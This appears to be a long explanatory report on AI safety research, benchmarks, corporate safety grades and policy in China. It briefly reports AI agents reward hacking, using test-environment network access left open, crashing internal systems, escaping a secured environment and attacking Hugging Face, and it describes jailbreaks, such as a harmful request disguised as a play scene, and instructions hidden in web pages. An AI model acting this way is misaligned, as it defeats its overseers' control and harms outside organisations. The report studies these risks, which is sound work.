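"AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey" names four aims of alignment: robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality. It divides the work into two parts. "Forward alignment" means training a system to behave as intended, for example by having people rate its answers. "Backward alignment" means checking whether the training worked and governing the system accordingly, through tests, interpretability and rules. If the checks find a problem, developers retrain the system, so the two parts form a cycle.

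The survey takes most of its individual ideas from Western work. These include reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted, and scalable oversight, the problem of supervising a system whose work is too hard for people to check. The survey's own contribution is its arrangement of these ideas, which helps practical researchers see how a familiar technique, such as learning from human ratings, relates to stranger worries about deceptive systems.

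The survey wasn't a purely Chinese response to Western ideas either. Its authors included researchers at Cambridge and Carnegie Mellon University, as well as Brian Tse and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia, an organisation that aims to spread these ideas in China. The survey is one of the main works that spread them there.

### SALAD-Bench

In early 2024, Shanghai AI Laboratory and its collaborators released SALAD-Bench, a benchmark, or standard set of questions for comparing models. Its basic set has 21,318 harmful or risky questions, sorted into 6 domains, 16 tasks and 66 categories. According to *The State of AI Safety in China*, the categories include biological and chemical harms, malware, critical infrastructure and psychological manipulation.

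A model answers the questions, and a second model called MD-Judge, trained for this task, marks each answer as safe or unsafe. About 5,000 further questions use "jailbreaks", prompts written to get round a model's refusals, such as a request for a poison recipe disguised as a scene in a play. Around 200 others test defences against such attacks, and some 4,000 multiple-choice questions test whether a model can tell safe answers from unsafe ones.

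The basic set's reliance on Western work is unusually easy to measure, because the sources of its questions are known. Two collections released by the American company Anthropic supplied 4,843 of the questions, or 23%. The team generated another 15,433, or 72%, with a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 that it had altered to produce harmful questions. The rest came from smaller public collections. The Chinese contribution was the three-level classification, the scale, the judge and the decision to test attacks and defences together.

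A high score on SALAD-Bench means that a model refuses dangerous requests. It is weak evidence of whether the model could help a weapon-maker if its safeguards failed, because measuring that requires a test of knowledge and skill. Many Western benchmarks of the time shared this limit.

Other Chinese benchmarks draw on Western work in a similar way. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a report by the American think tank IAPS, notes that Shanghai AI Laboratory's widely used testing platform, OpenCompass, includes TruthfulQA and Adversarial GLUE. Researchers in Britain and the United States created both tests. OpenEval, from Tianjin University, tests models for "power-seeking", "self-awareness", "reward myopia" and cooperation with other AI systems. Anthropic had published tests under very similar headings in 2022.

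### Zhou Bowen's 45-degree rule

The best-known Chinese idea about how fast safety should advance is the "45-degree balance law", which Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory proposed in a speech at the 2024 World AI Conference. Under this law, every gain in an AI system's capability should come with an equal gain in safety, so that plotting one against the other gives a 45-degree line.

The idea is easy to remember, and it gives labs that build models a reason to do safety research without requiring them to stop building. Labenz found it useful. He thought China was visibly below the line, based on Concordia's safety and capability scores for 47 models.

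However, whether a model falls below the line depends on the scales chosen for the axes. Suppose a capability index rises from 100 to 130 between two models, while the score on a safety test rises from 60 to 75 out of 100. Safety has gained 15 points for 30 points of capability, so the slope is one half. If the testers mark the same test out of 200, the safety score rises from 120 to 150 and the slope is one, even though the models are the same. The rule doesn't specify how much safety is worth one unit of capability, so anyone applying it has to decide that first. Many safety scores also stop at 100%, while a capability index can keep rising.

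Even equal gains might not be enough. The expected harm from a model is roughly the chance that its safeguards fail multiplied by the resulting damage. If a new model could do ten times as much damage as the old one, its safeguards would have to fail a tenth as often to keep the expected harm the same. That could mean refusing 99% of dangerous requests instead of 90%. On a graph of refusal rates, this nine-point gain might look like slow or fast progress, depending on the scale.

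Yang and colleagues, with Zhou as last author, developed the idea in *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024). They set out three layers of research. The first uses training to make a system roughly follow human values, the second lets people inspect the system's reasoning and intervene in it, and the third aims at systems that can examine and correct their own reasoning. The list is reasonable, but the paper gives no common unit for the two axes and no rule for what a developer must do after falling below the line.

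### The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia came closer to a usable rule in July 2025 with the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. The Cognitive Revolution calls it China's first comprehensive framework for managing severe risks from general-purpose AI. The framework has six steps for developers: identify the risks, set thresholds, analyse the model, judge the result against the thresholds, reduce the risk, and put people in charge of the process.

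For each danger, the framework sets a yellow line as an early warning and a red line for unacceptable risk. A model below both lines is in the green zone, and its developer may release it with routine monitoring. If a model crosses the yellow line, the developer should strengthen safeguards and restrict access, and if it crosses the red line, the developer should suspend development or deployment.

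To assess a model's risk, the assessor considers the setting in which people will use it, who or what might cause harm, and which of the model's abilities would make that harm possible. For example, a model that can correct mistakes in laboratory procedures for growing a virus is more dangerous if strangers can download it than if only a hospital's staff can use it. A test of the model's knowledge alone wouldn't capture that difference.

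The framework ties dangerous abilities to safeguards, as policies published by Anthropic and OpenAI in 2023 had done. The yellow line also has a Western precedent, since Google DeepMind's 2024 policy already provided for early-warning tests. A more important difference is that the American companies wrote policies for their own models, while a state-backed laboratory and a nonprofit wrote the Chinese framework largely for others to adopt. Its publication therefore commits no commercial developer to anything.

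The framework cites the 45-degree rule but doesn't depend on it. An assessor can determine whether a model has crossed one of the framework's lines without plotting safety against capability, so the framework is easier to check than the rule, although setting the lines still takes judgement.

The laboratory tried out the method in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), to which Concordia contributed. It covered seven dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, manipulation of people, uncontrolled AI research by AI systems, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between systems. No model crossed a red line. Most were in the yellow zone for manipulation, but none reached it for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. The laboratory could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks, and it called for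 more detailed study of how an attack might happen. These results describe the models of mid-2025, and much more capable ones have appeared since.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described the report in his newsletter, Import AI, as a thorough assessment, about 100 pages long, of some 20 Chinese and Western models. He wrote that the findings "rhyme with" those of Western laboratories. His outside opinion is useful because Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and has no obvious reason to flatter them. Some agreement is likely when two groups examine many of the same models for the same dangers, so the agreement is better evidence that Shanghai AI Laboratory can do this kind of testing competently than that the laboratory has found something new.

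### Safety as an immune system

Zhou is also the last author of *R²AI* (2025), short for "resistant and resilient AI", a position paper that reports no test of its argument. It argues that current methods mostly add protections after a system is built, and that attackers keep finding ways round them. Some researchers want to build systems that are safe from the start. The paper favours that approach but questions whether designers can foresee every danger in an open-ended world.

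The paper models its answer on the immune system. The AI should resist known threats and recover from new ones, learning from each. A fast component would handle ordinary cases, and a slower one would consider difficult ones. Developers would expose the system to simulated attacks in a "safety wind tunnel" and use the results in training, so that safety and capability develop together.

As Labenz points out, the opening paragraph of *R²AI* cites *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024), which proposed that an AI system should come with something close to a proof of safety. Engineers would write down a model of the world and a precise statement of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier would use the model to check that the system's actions lead only to those outcomes. *R²AI* takes this ambition seriously but models its approach on an immune system, which offers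 no proof of safety and sometimes learns about a disease by catching it.

This is also the weak point of the analogy. A body can survive most infections and be stronger afterwards, but a system that learned about loss of control by losing control might not get a second chance. The wind tunnel is meant to prevent that by letting the system learn those lessons in simulation. How well it worked would depend on whether the simulated attacks resembled real ones, which is similar to the problem of unforeseen dangers that the paper began with.

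### Research on what happens inside models

In 2024 Concordia found that Chinese groups did much less work on interpretability than on other topics, partly because most interpretability work used models too small to be included in the database. The subject has since become more prominent. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, a 2026 Concordia newsletter, highlighted papers on interpretability, agent security and AI for science.

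*Mechanistic Origin of Moral Indifference in Language Models* (2026) belongs to this newer work. Developers usually judge a model's values by what it says. The paper starts from the concern that a model can give acceptable answers while its internal representations, the patterns of numbers that represent ideas, remain unaligned. Such a model might behave well in tests but badly in a rare situation its developers hadn't thought of. As the title suggests, the paper looks for the source of the problem inside the model.

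Labenz called the opening of the paper's abstract a "total LessWrong cultural victory". Western writers on alignment have worried for years about systems that only appear to share human values. Machine-learning researchers have an older and more ordinary version of this worry, that a model may get the right answers in training for the wrong reasons. The opening clearly resembles what the alignment writers say, but Labenz is inferring from one sentence that the idea came from LessWrong.

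Another paper from the same month, *SafeSeek*, tries to locate the parts of a model responsible for safety-related behaviour, such as refusing a request. According to its abstract, earlier methods relied on measures that suited one kind of task and failed on others. Making this technical criticism would have required a good knowledge of the existing literature.

### How much of it is copied

Labenz thought he could find an American counterpart for nearly every Chinese paper he looked at. He mentioned work on AI systems that copy themselves and on models that notice when someone is testing them, among other subjects. But he chose about ten papers from a database that adds more than 50 a month, judged some by their titles and abstracts, and said he hadn't studied *SafeSeek*. Although the subjects overlap, his sample can't show how often Chinese researchers follow a particular Western result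 or what they add to it.

Chinese safety papers take much of their vocabulary from Western work. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* grouped several papers from early 2025 under "superalignment", a word OpenAI had made popular in 2023 for the problem of aligning systems more capable than people. Researchers at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory and a Chinese institute worked to improve Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model with a written list of principles. All research fields spread partly through borrowed vocabulary, and a researcher in Toronto or Zurich would use the same terms.

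Some Chinese groups changed the Western methods they adopted. *Safe RLHF* (Dai and colleagues, 2023), from the Peking University group that led the alignment survey, is one example. It modifies the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people choose which of two answers they prefer and developers train the model towards the preferred kind. If answers should be both helpful and harmless, people have to combine two judgements into one, and they may not know whether to choose a useful but dangerous answer or a safe but useless one.

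The Peking group asked raters to judge helpfulness and harm separately, then used the helpfulness ratings to train a reward score *R* and the harm ratings to train a cost score *C*. The model learned to maximise the average of *R* while keeping the average of *C* at or below zero. During training, the penalty for harm rose automatically when the model's answers became too harmful and fell when they became safer. Researchers in robotics and control had long used this kind of constraint, but applying it to the conflict between helpful and harmless answers was a real improvement on a Western method.

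The same group has also produced a result that is harder to describe as an adaptation. Researchers at Princeton and elsewhere had already shown that a little further training can undo a model's good behaviour. In *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2025), Ji and colleagues suggested that this happens because models are elastic. On their account, alignment training uses far less data than the model's initial training on text, so when later training disturbs the model, it tends to return towards what it learned first. In their experiments the effect was stronger in larger models and in models that had seen more text, which suggests that alignment may not get easier with scale. The paper won a best-paper award at the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, one of the main conferences on language and AI.

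An award for one paper is better evidence of quality than the senior authors' past honours, which Concordia relied on in 2024, but it doesn't show how good the hundreds of other papers are.

There are also signs that Western researchers use Chinese safety work. In 2024, the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle introduced WildGuard, a tool for detecting harmful requests and answers. It tested the tool on two datasets from the Peking University group and compared it with MD-Judge, the marker built for SALAD-Bench. The Center for AI Safety included a paper from ByteDance's Responsible AI team in its list of the best safety papers of 2023. The paper was about "unlearning", which means removing particular knowledge or behaviour from a trained model. ByteDance's researchers were in the United States, so the example is weaker evidence about research in China. These cases show Western groups using Chinese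 data and tools, but they show less clearly that Chinese groups set the questions other people work on.

At an event around the 2026 conference in Shanghai, Labenz saw a presentation that might eventually be a stronger case. It concerned models made up of many "experts", groups of parameters of which only some are active at a time. The researchers proposed isolating dangerous knowledge in particular experts, then switching those off or removing them. A developer could let anyone download the rest of the model while withholding the experts that contain knowledge of how to make a pathogen. This would be especially useful in China, where many leading developers release their models' parameters.

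AE Studio, an American company, published similar work with Anthropic in July 2026. According to the show notes for Labenz's episode, the idea arose independently in China. It may have, but the American work built on gradient routing, a method public since October 2024, and the Chinese team could have started from the same paper. Until the team publishes its own paper, nobody can check what it cites or whether the method works.

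When Chinese research differs from Western research, it is often in emphasis. Labenz thought Chinese groups paid more attention to robots. One Chinese group showed in November 2025 that small disturbances to images or instructions could make robot-control models fail, and followed this in April 2026 with a training method that made the models more resistant. *AI Safety in China #23* reported work on safer models for designing proteins, since a tool that helps make a medicine may also help make a toxin.

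Distinctively Chinese values play a limited part in this work. Shanghai AI Laboratory's FLAMES benchmark tests for values such as harmony, alongside standard questions about harm. But when Labenz asked several people whether anyone was trying to base an AI system's character on Confucian thought, much as Anthropic has written a constitution for its models, he found nobody who was. One professor told him that their generation probably knew less traditional philosophy than any other in Chinese history, because they were all engineers.

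## Tests of Chinese models and grades for their developers

Most Chinese safety researchers work at universities and state-backed laboratories, while companies build most of the models that people use. If the research reaches those companies, it should affect how their models behave in tests and what the companies publish, promise and change. Chinese developers did clearly worse than OpenAI and Anthropic on both measures in 2026. They trailed other Western companies by less, and some of that gap came from what the graders chose to count.

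### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades nine developers on 37 indicators. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI and other technologies. It collected public documents and questionnaire answers up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts used this material to grade each company in six areas, from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0 points), and the institute averaged their assessments.

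| Company | Home | Score | Grade | Grade in winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | United States | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 | D+ | D |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | China | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | United States | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | D |
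| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | not graded |

All three Chinese companies got an F for risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities and the use of outside testers. They also got an F for existential safety, as did Meta, xAI and Mistral. The Chinese companies did better on "current harms", where the evidence includes their models' benchmark results. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a C- in this category, a little behind OpenAI's C and well ahead of Meta's D-. The reviewers found Alibaba's benchmark results stronger than they had expected.

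The Chinese companies fall furthest behind on the parts of the index that reward published policies. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing. One is whether the company reports to a scheme run by the G7, which doesn't include China, and another is whether it answered the institute's own questionnaire. Z.ai was the only one of the three Chinese companies to answer, and it finished 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud, so answering can't have helped its overall score much. A company that tested its models carefully but kept the results private would score badly, as would one that did no testing.

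One of the seven experts, Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, was Chinese. The individual grades are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether he judged the Chinese companies differently.

The main recommendations to the three Chinese companies are the same, word for word. Each should publish a safety framework, set up a channel for whistleblowers and do its own safety research instead of deferring to regulators. The reviewers called leaving existential safety entirely to the government "complete passivity". They credited Z.ai with building some safety research into its products and Alibaba with disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave, but they listed no progress by DeepSeek.

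### The gap without OpenAI and Anthropic

Nathan Labenz argued on The Cognitive Revolution that much of the reported safety gap between the United States and China would disappear if OpenAI and Anthropic were set aside. He was talking about models' safeguards against misuse, not the Future of Life Institute's grades, but the grades make the effect of excluding those two companies easy to see.

The five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74, a gap of 1.04 points. Excluding OpenAI and Anthropic lowers the American average to 1.33 and shrinks the gap by about 44%, to 0.59.

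Dropping the two best scores from any list lowers its average, so some narrowing was inevitable. Also dropping Z.ai, the best of the Chinese companies, lowers the Chinese average to 0.67 and widens the gap again to 0.66. Much of that gap is due to Google DeepMind, since Meta and xAI alone average just under 1, about a quarter of a point above the Chinese companies.

For safeguards, Labenz relied partly on Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that tests how easily people can get round a model's refusals. Gleave found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were the hardest to break, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok were easier, and Chinese models were the easiest.

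### Concordia's Risk Monitor

Labenz's other source was the Frontier AI Risk Monitor, for which Concordia AI periodically tests models. The monitor gives each model a capability score and a safety score in each area of risk. A model that knows a lot of virology but reliably refuses to help with weapons poses a limited danger, as does one that answers every question but knows little. The worrying models combine high capability with weak safeguards. Concordia therefore calculates a Risk Index based on both scores.

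The first results, from the third quarter of 2025, covered 15 developers and four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. Concordia's *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* reported that over the previous year the highest Risk Index on record had risen by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. These increases describe the riskiest models rather than typical ones, and the record cannot fall when later models score lower. Scores for OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low throughout, while those for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax rose early and then fell.

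In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. The state's rules may partly explain this, at least for Chinese models. Chinese companies have had to get good at training models to refuse because of TC260's refusal tests, but no comparable rule requires them to check whether a model deceives its operators.

In August, Concordia announced that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. This is compatible with the May finding if abilities improved faster than safeguards. On 19 July, Concordia had launched a second version of the platform, which covers 47 models and adds manipulation as a fifth area. Comparisons with 2025 therefore have to allow for changes in the tests.

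The evidence for these trends comes only from Concordia, although Gleave's separate tests produced a similar ranking of the developers. Concordia publishes the scores in both Chinese and English and has no obvious motive to make Chinese models look worse than they are.

### What CAICT found

CAICT, the industry ministry's testing body, has also published results unflattering to Chinese developers. In July 2025 it tested 15 openly available coding models: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated two of the 15 high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable", the lowest-risk category.

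According to Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China, people without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts when testers asked for it in ordinary language. In 9.5% of cases, the code could have done real harm without any changes. The models refused fewer than 40% of the more sophisticated attempts to trick them. When testers supplied existing code and asked for a malicious version, the models resisted 53.7% of the time. A Chinese state body found and published these serious failures, which involve a danger that Western safety researchers also test for.

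CAICT's safety testing also covers content security. CAICT and Ant Group tested DeepSeek's R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. According to ChinAI, 6% of those reasoning passages touched on sensitive categories, which CAICT called a new type of content security risk. CAICT also observed that foreign tests focus on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests focus on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values.

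CAICT broadened its tests in February 2026 with AI Safety Benchmark 2.0, which added a "frontier safety" category covering deception, self-awareness, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. The early 2026 results covered agents that run on devices such as phones. These agents produced little harmful content, but many couldn't reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. Concordia pointed out in a later issue of AI Safety in China that the tests CAICT had scheduled for the first half of the year covered only part of the new benchmark, and that it was unclear when the rest would follow.

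CAICT's tests also put little pressure on any one company. Companies volunteer for them and receive certificates afterwards, so those that expect to do well are more likely to sign up. CAICT usually leaves out the models' names, which makes the results less useful to buyers. For example, it reported that two of the 15 coding models were high risk but did not name the two.

### British and American government tests

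Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026. A week later the UK AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published the results of a joint test in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). This was unusually quick. In June the Washington think tank CNAS had complained in *Red Lines* (2026) that the US Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models, each weeks or months late.

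The institutes gave the models two tasks. The first, ExploitBench, contains 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites, and measures how far a model gets towards turning each flaw into a working attack. The second simulates a 32-step attack on a company network with about 20 computers, which the institutes estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the results.

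| Measure | Leading US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average ExploitBench score | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| Flaws that led to full control, out of 41 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Average steps completed in the network attack, out of 32 | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

On a simulated network that nobody was defending, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest American model did so six or seven times in ten. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small and poorly defended company networks on its own if it was told to and given a way in.

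Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from helping with any of this. The institutes had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure what the models could do, so the table compares raw ability. The gap would be smaller for a criminal choosing a tool, because the public gets the American models with those safeguards on, and the stronger ones would refuse at least some of the work.

An earlier analysis by the British institute estimated that open models were four to seven months behind the leading models, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. A Lawfare article also placed Kimi K3 about six months behind. If these estimates are right, anything the leading American models can do today will be available without working safeguards within about six months.

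In an older American test, which CAISI reported in September 2025, agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times as likely as agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions, such as commands an attacker has hidden in a web page. CNAS still relied on that figure in 2026, although DeepSeek had released newer models by then.

The French nonprofit SaferAI reached a similar verdict on GLM-5.2, finding it only a few months behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in ability but far behind in safety, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The agreement matters because the US government, as China's rival, has reasons to find fault. The government has since given CAISI a name that sounds more like a competitor's. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and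 Standards for Super Intelligence.

### The dispute over open weights

Weak safeguards matter more when anyone can download the model. A company that runs its own model can watch for suspicious requests and close accounts. Once it releases the weights, other people can run the model on their own machines and train it to stop refusing requests. The company can't recall it. Most leading Chinese developers release weights, while the leading American companies keep their best models closed.

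According to Labenz, American safety researchers usually ask what the worst person could do with a model, whereas Chinese regulation applies to services. The assumption behind the Chinese approach is that hardly anyone can run the largest models without the backing of a business. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, it needs 1.4 terabytes of memory, roughly a hundred times what an ordinary laptop has. A teenager in distress will therefore use it through an app, whose owner the government can regulate.

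The argument is weaker for criminal groups and foreign governments, which can rent or buy enough servers. Officials and researchers also seemed to believe that China could withdraw a released model within its borders by pressuring cloud companies and delisting it. Labenz thought this plausible for China, but no other government has that much control over its internet, so a dangerous release would be permanent everywhere else. A pathogen made abroad could still reach China.

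CAICT's 2025 report, which ChinAI translated, acknowledges that open-source communities lower the barrier to misuse and mentions KawaiiGPT, a black-market tool that spread on the code-sharing site GitHub. Two legal scholars at Tongji University, Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, have proposed a permanent centre to assess open models. They would sort models by capability and by how widely they can spread, and be strictest with capable models that could do serious damage if misused. They didn't think open models urgently needed regulation yet, but warned that a jump in capability could change that quickly.

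Open release also benefits safety. Outsiders can test an open model without the developer's permission. When OpenAI's agents attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026, its defenders used open models to help fight them off.

But Beijing tolerates open release mainly for reasons other than safety. Graham Webster argued in Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* that officials must have judged the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable, since they allowed all three to be released. They could weigh those risks against the prestige and goodwill that come from sharing good models. Singapore's national AI programme built a model on Qwen, and Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* counts more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen on Hugging Face. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reported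 that the day after Kimi K3's release, Xi Jinping told the conference in Shanghai to seize a "rare, historic opportunity" to encourage open source.

Some American critics object to the open release of Chinese models for reasons that have little to do with alignment or weapons. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) called open release a deliberate strategy to make the world depend on China and compared the models to Huawei's network equipment. It also found that the United States had no open alternative at a competitive price. A Chinese official might reasonably conclude from the report that American worries about open weights are partly about market share.

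Some signs suggest that the policy could tighten. The Jamestown Foundation expects "tiered governance", with different treatment for different models. In October Concordia concluded that China's new export controls on AI did not mean the end of open weights. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium thinks only a major security incident would change Beijing's mind. She suggested in Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that China would then shut down releases rather than tell others what had happened, as with Covid-19. Companies also have commercial reasons to close their models. According to the newsletter AI Under Heaven, Alibaba kept Qwen 3.7 closed before it opened Qwen 3.8.

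### What the companies have promised and published

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies from several countries, including Zhipu AI, promised to publish safety frameworks that would set limits on severe risks. Labenz says the Chinese signatories never published theirs, which he regards as a real failure. The Future of Life Institute also found no published framework from Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek.

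It is less clear how much Z.ai's broken promise has harmed safety, because the companies that kept the promise often published frameworks that bind them to little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the frameworks that twelve developers had published after Seoul. The median score was about 18%, and a company that combined the best practices of all twelve would score 54%. Many of the commitments were too vague for anyone to tell whether a company had kept them. The Future of Life Institute added that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had since weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally.

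Chinese companies have been more willing to sign domestic commitments. Seventeen signed general safety commitments in December 2024, and 13 signed commitments on the safety of AI agents in February 2026, under an industry alliance that works with CAICT. The agent commitments came just before OpenClaw, a program that lets a model carry out tasks on a user's computer, became a craze in China, so the companies had noticed the risks of agents before the government issued most of its warnings.

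The research firm SemiAnalysis looked for published safety test results for 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, only 31 models had published results of their own, and only nine had them by launch day.

The 3.6% figure somewhat overstates the problem, because the count starts in 2021, before ChatGPT, and gives minor variants the same weight as flagship models. Labenz said that five of ten companies publish safety evaluations. Both figures can be true, because he counted companies rather than models, so a company that released 80 models and published an evaluation of only one would still be among his five. SemiAnalysis gave no figure for American companies, and it acknowledged that Chinese developers may run tests they don't publish.

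It also found that no major Chinese developer had released a leading text model with public tests for all three of cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Shanghai AI Laboratory has tested for these dangers since 2025, and its AI45Lab team has since updated the assessment, so companies could have borrowed a method from a laboratory in their own country.

### Changes in late 2026

Several companies took new steps in the second half of 2026. ByteDance's new data and safety department, which according to TechNode deals mostly with data, is the hardest to interpret. The steps by Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek are easier to assess because they concern specific models or faults.

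In September, Concordia reported that Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in stages rather than to everyone at once. A developer loses some revenue and attention by holding a model back, so doing this is stronger evidence that it takes safety seriously than a pledge is, especially if Z.ai's own tests prompted the decision.

Z.ai had also kept a public list of software flaws found by GLM-5.3, which the company said were already public. Colville, now at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reports in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that Z.ai later took the list down and announced that it would publish future findings through state databases. Colville sees this as a sign that a company's openness lasts only as long as the government allows.

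At the end of October, three months after the British and American test had found no resistance, Concordia reported that Moonshot had restricted Kimi's use for cyberattacks. In November, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) found that the newer model almost always refused direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, but that its safeguards were easy to defeat. The July and November tests used different methods, so they don't measure Moonshot's progress precisely. Together they suggest that the company had taught the model to refuse but hadn't stopped determined users from getting around the refusals.

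DeepSeek's work concerned reward hacking by agents. A paper co-written by the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, warns that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy", as The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) noted. In June Alibaba's Qwen team had described reward hacking as an inevitable result of training a model hard towards an imperfect goal. Western alignment researchers would recognise that argument. Companies also have a commercial reason to work on the problem, since customers don't want a coding agent that cheats.

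Chinese technical papers disclose some incidents too. Colville found accounts of agents that used network access left open in their test environments, and of agents that crashed a company's internal systems. None described an agent breaking out of a properly secured environment or attacking an outside organisation, as OpenAI's had. Such an incident may have happened without being made public, since rules from 2025 require companies to report serious incidents only to the authorities.

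### Neglect, or a division of labour

The simplest explanation for this record is that Chinese companies neglect frontier safety. They are trying to catch up, they have less computing power than their American rivals, and customers rarely ask about biological weapons. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, wondered whether Chinese AI was yet advanced enough to encounter the risks that American companies discuss, and suggested that developers might have to speed up before they could "feel the risks". His remarks fit what a visitor to the Shanghai conference heard, that laboratories treat safety as a matter of compliance.

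Labenz's best guess, a more charitable one, is that companies and officials both accept that the government sets standards, so a company that published its own limits on dangerous capabilities would be overstepping. American companies write safety frameworks partly because their government has mostly left the job to them, whereas a Chinese company without one may be waiting for instructions from its government.

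Chinese AI companies act fast when given new rules. In summer 2026, Alibaba took the agent features of its Qwen app offline until it could work out how to comply with new rules on human-like AI services. Trivium China's *ByteDance joins Ali in pulling AI agents offline* (2026) reported that ByteDance did the same with Doubao about a week later. Few American companies have withdrawn popular features so readily. Chinese companies would probably respond in a similar way to a rule on biological weapons or deceptive agents.

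As of autumn 2026, China had no rule requiring developers to assess a model because of what it can do. SemiAnalysis found that Beijing's binding rules instead mainly govern applications and their effects on users. The government's latest safety framework lists models that deceive testers or seize resources as risks, but creates no duties linked to capability. CAICT's new benchmark nominally covers these dangers, but its tests are voluntary.

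The division of labour between the state and companies therefore explains quite well why Chinese companies publish so few policies of their own, but it explains the missing tests much less convincingly, because the state hasn't yet done its share of the work. If companies are privately testing whether their models could help with weapons or escape human control, they could show it by publishing results for one leading model, as several American competitors already do.

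## What Chinese scientists, students and the public say

In polls, people in China are among the most optimistic in the world about AI, which may be one reason companies there face little public demand for tests of catastrophic risks. But several of the country's most senior AI scientists warn that machines could escape human control or destroy humanity. Many people hold both attitudes. In a 2021 survey, most respondents said that AI as capable as people would endanger humanity's existence, and even more wanted someone to develop it.

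### Public optimism

In a 2025 KPMG poll of people in 47 countries, 69% of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, against 35% in the United States, according to The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) summarises a separate Ipsos poll, in which the share of Chinese respondents who saw more benefits than drawbacks rose by nine percentage points between 2022 and 2025, so experience with chatbots doesn't seem to have made the Chinese public warier.

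International polls often reach people online, so in China they tend to over-represent educated city-dwellers and under-represent farmers and the elderly. They also ask people to weigh AI's benefits against its risks overall, so someone who expects better medical diagnoses and a small chance of catastrophe could truthfully answer that the benefits are greater.

Vivian Wang, who wrote the *Times* article, suggested that opinion may differ between countries because of how each has used the technology and how its officials and business leaders have talked about it. If she is right, Chinese opinion could shift quickly when the official message changes.

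### Students at two elite universities

Nick Corvino and Boshen Li asked about extreme risks more directly in *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* (2024). In April 2024, they surveyed 510 students at Tsinghua and 518 at Peking University. They recruited through Treehole, an online message board open only to current students, and paid each respondent between 3 and 20 yuan. Many of these students will become influential, but they aren't representative of the country.

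Only 17% of the students agreed that AI could threaten the human race, while 64% disagreed. They ranked misaligned AI as the least likely of five causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. But when they ranked the risks of AI itself, more of them put existential risk first than any other risk except surveillance.

Corvino and Li compared their results with polls of American adults. The American figure in the first row comes from Ipsos, and the others from the research group Rethink Priorities.

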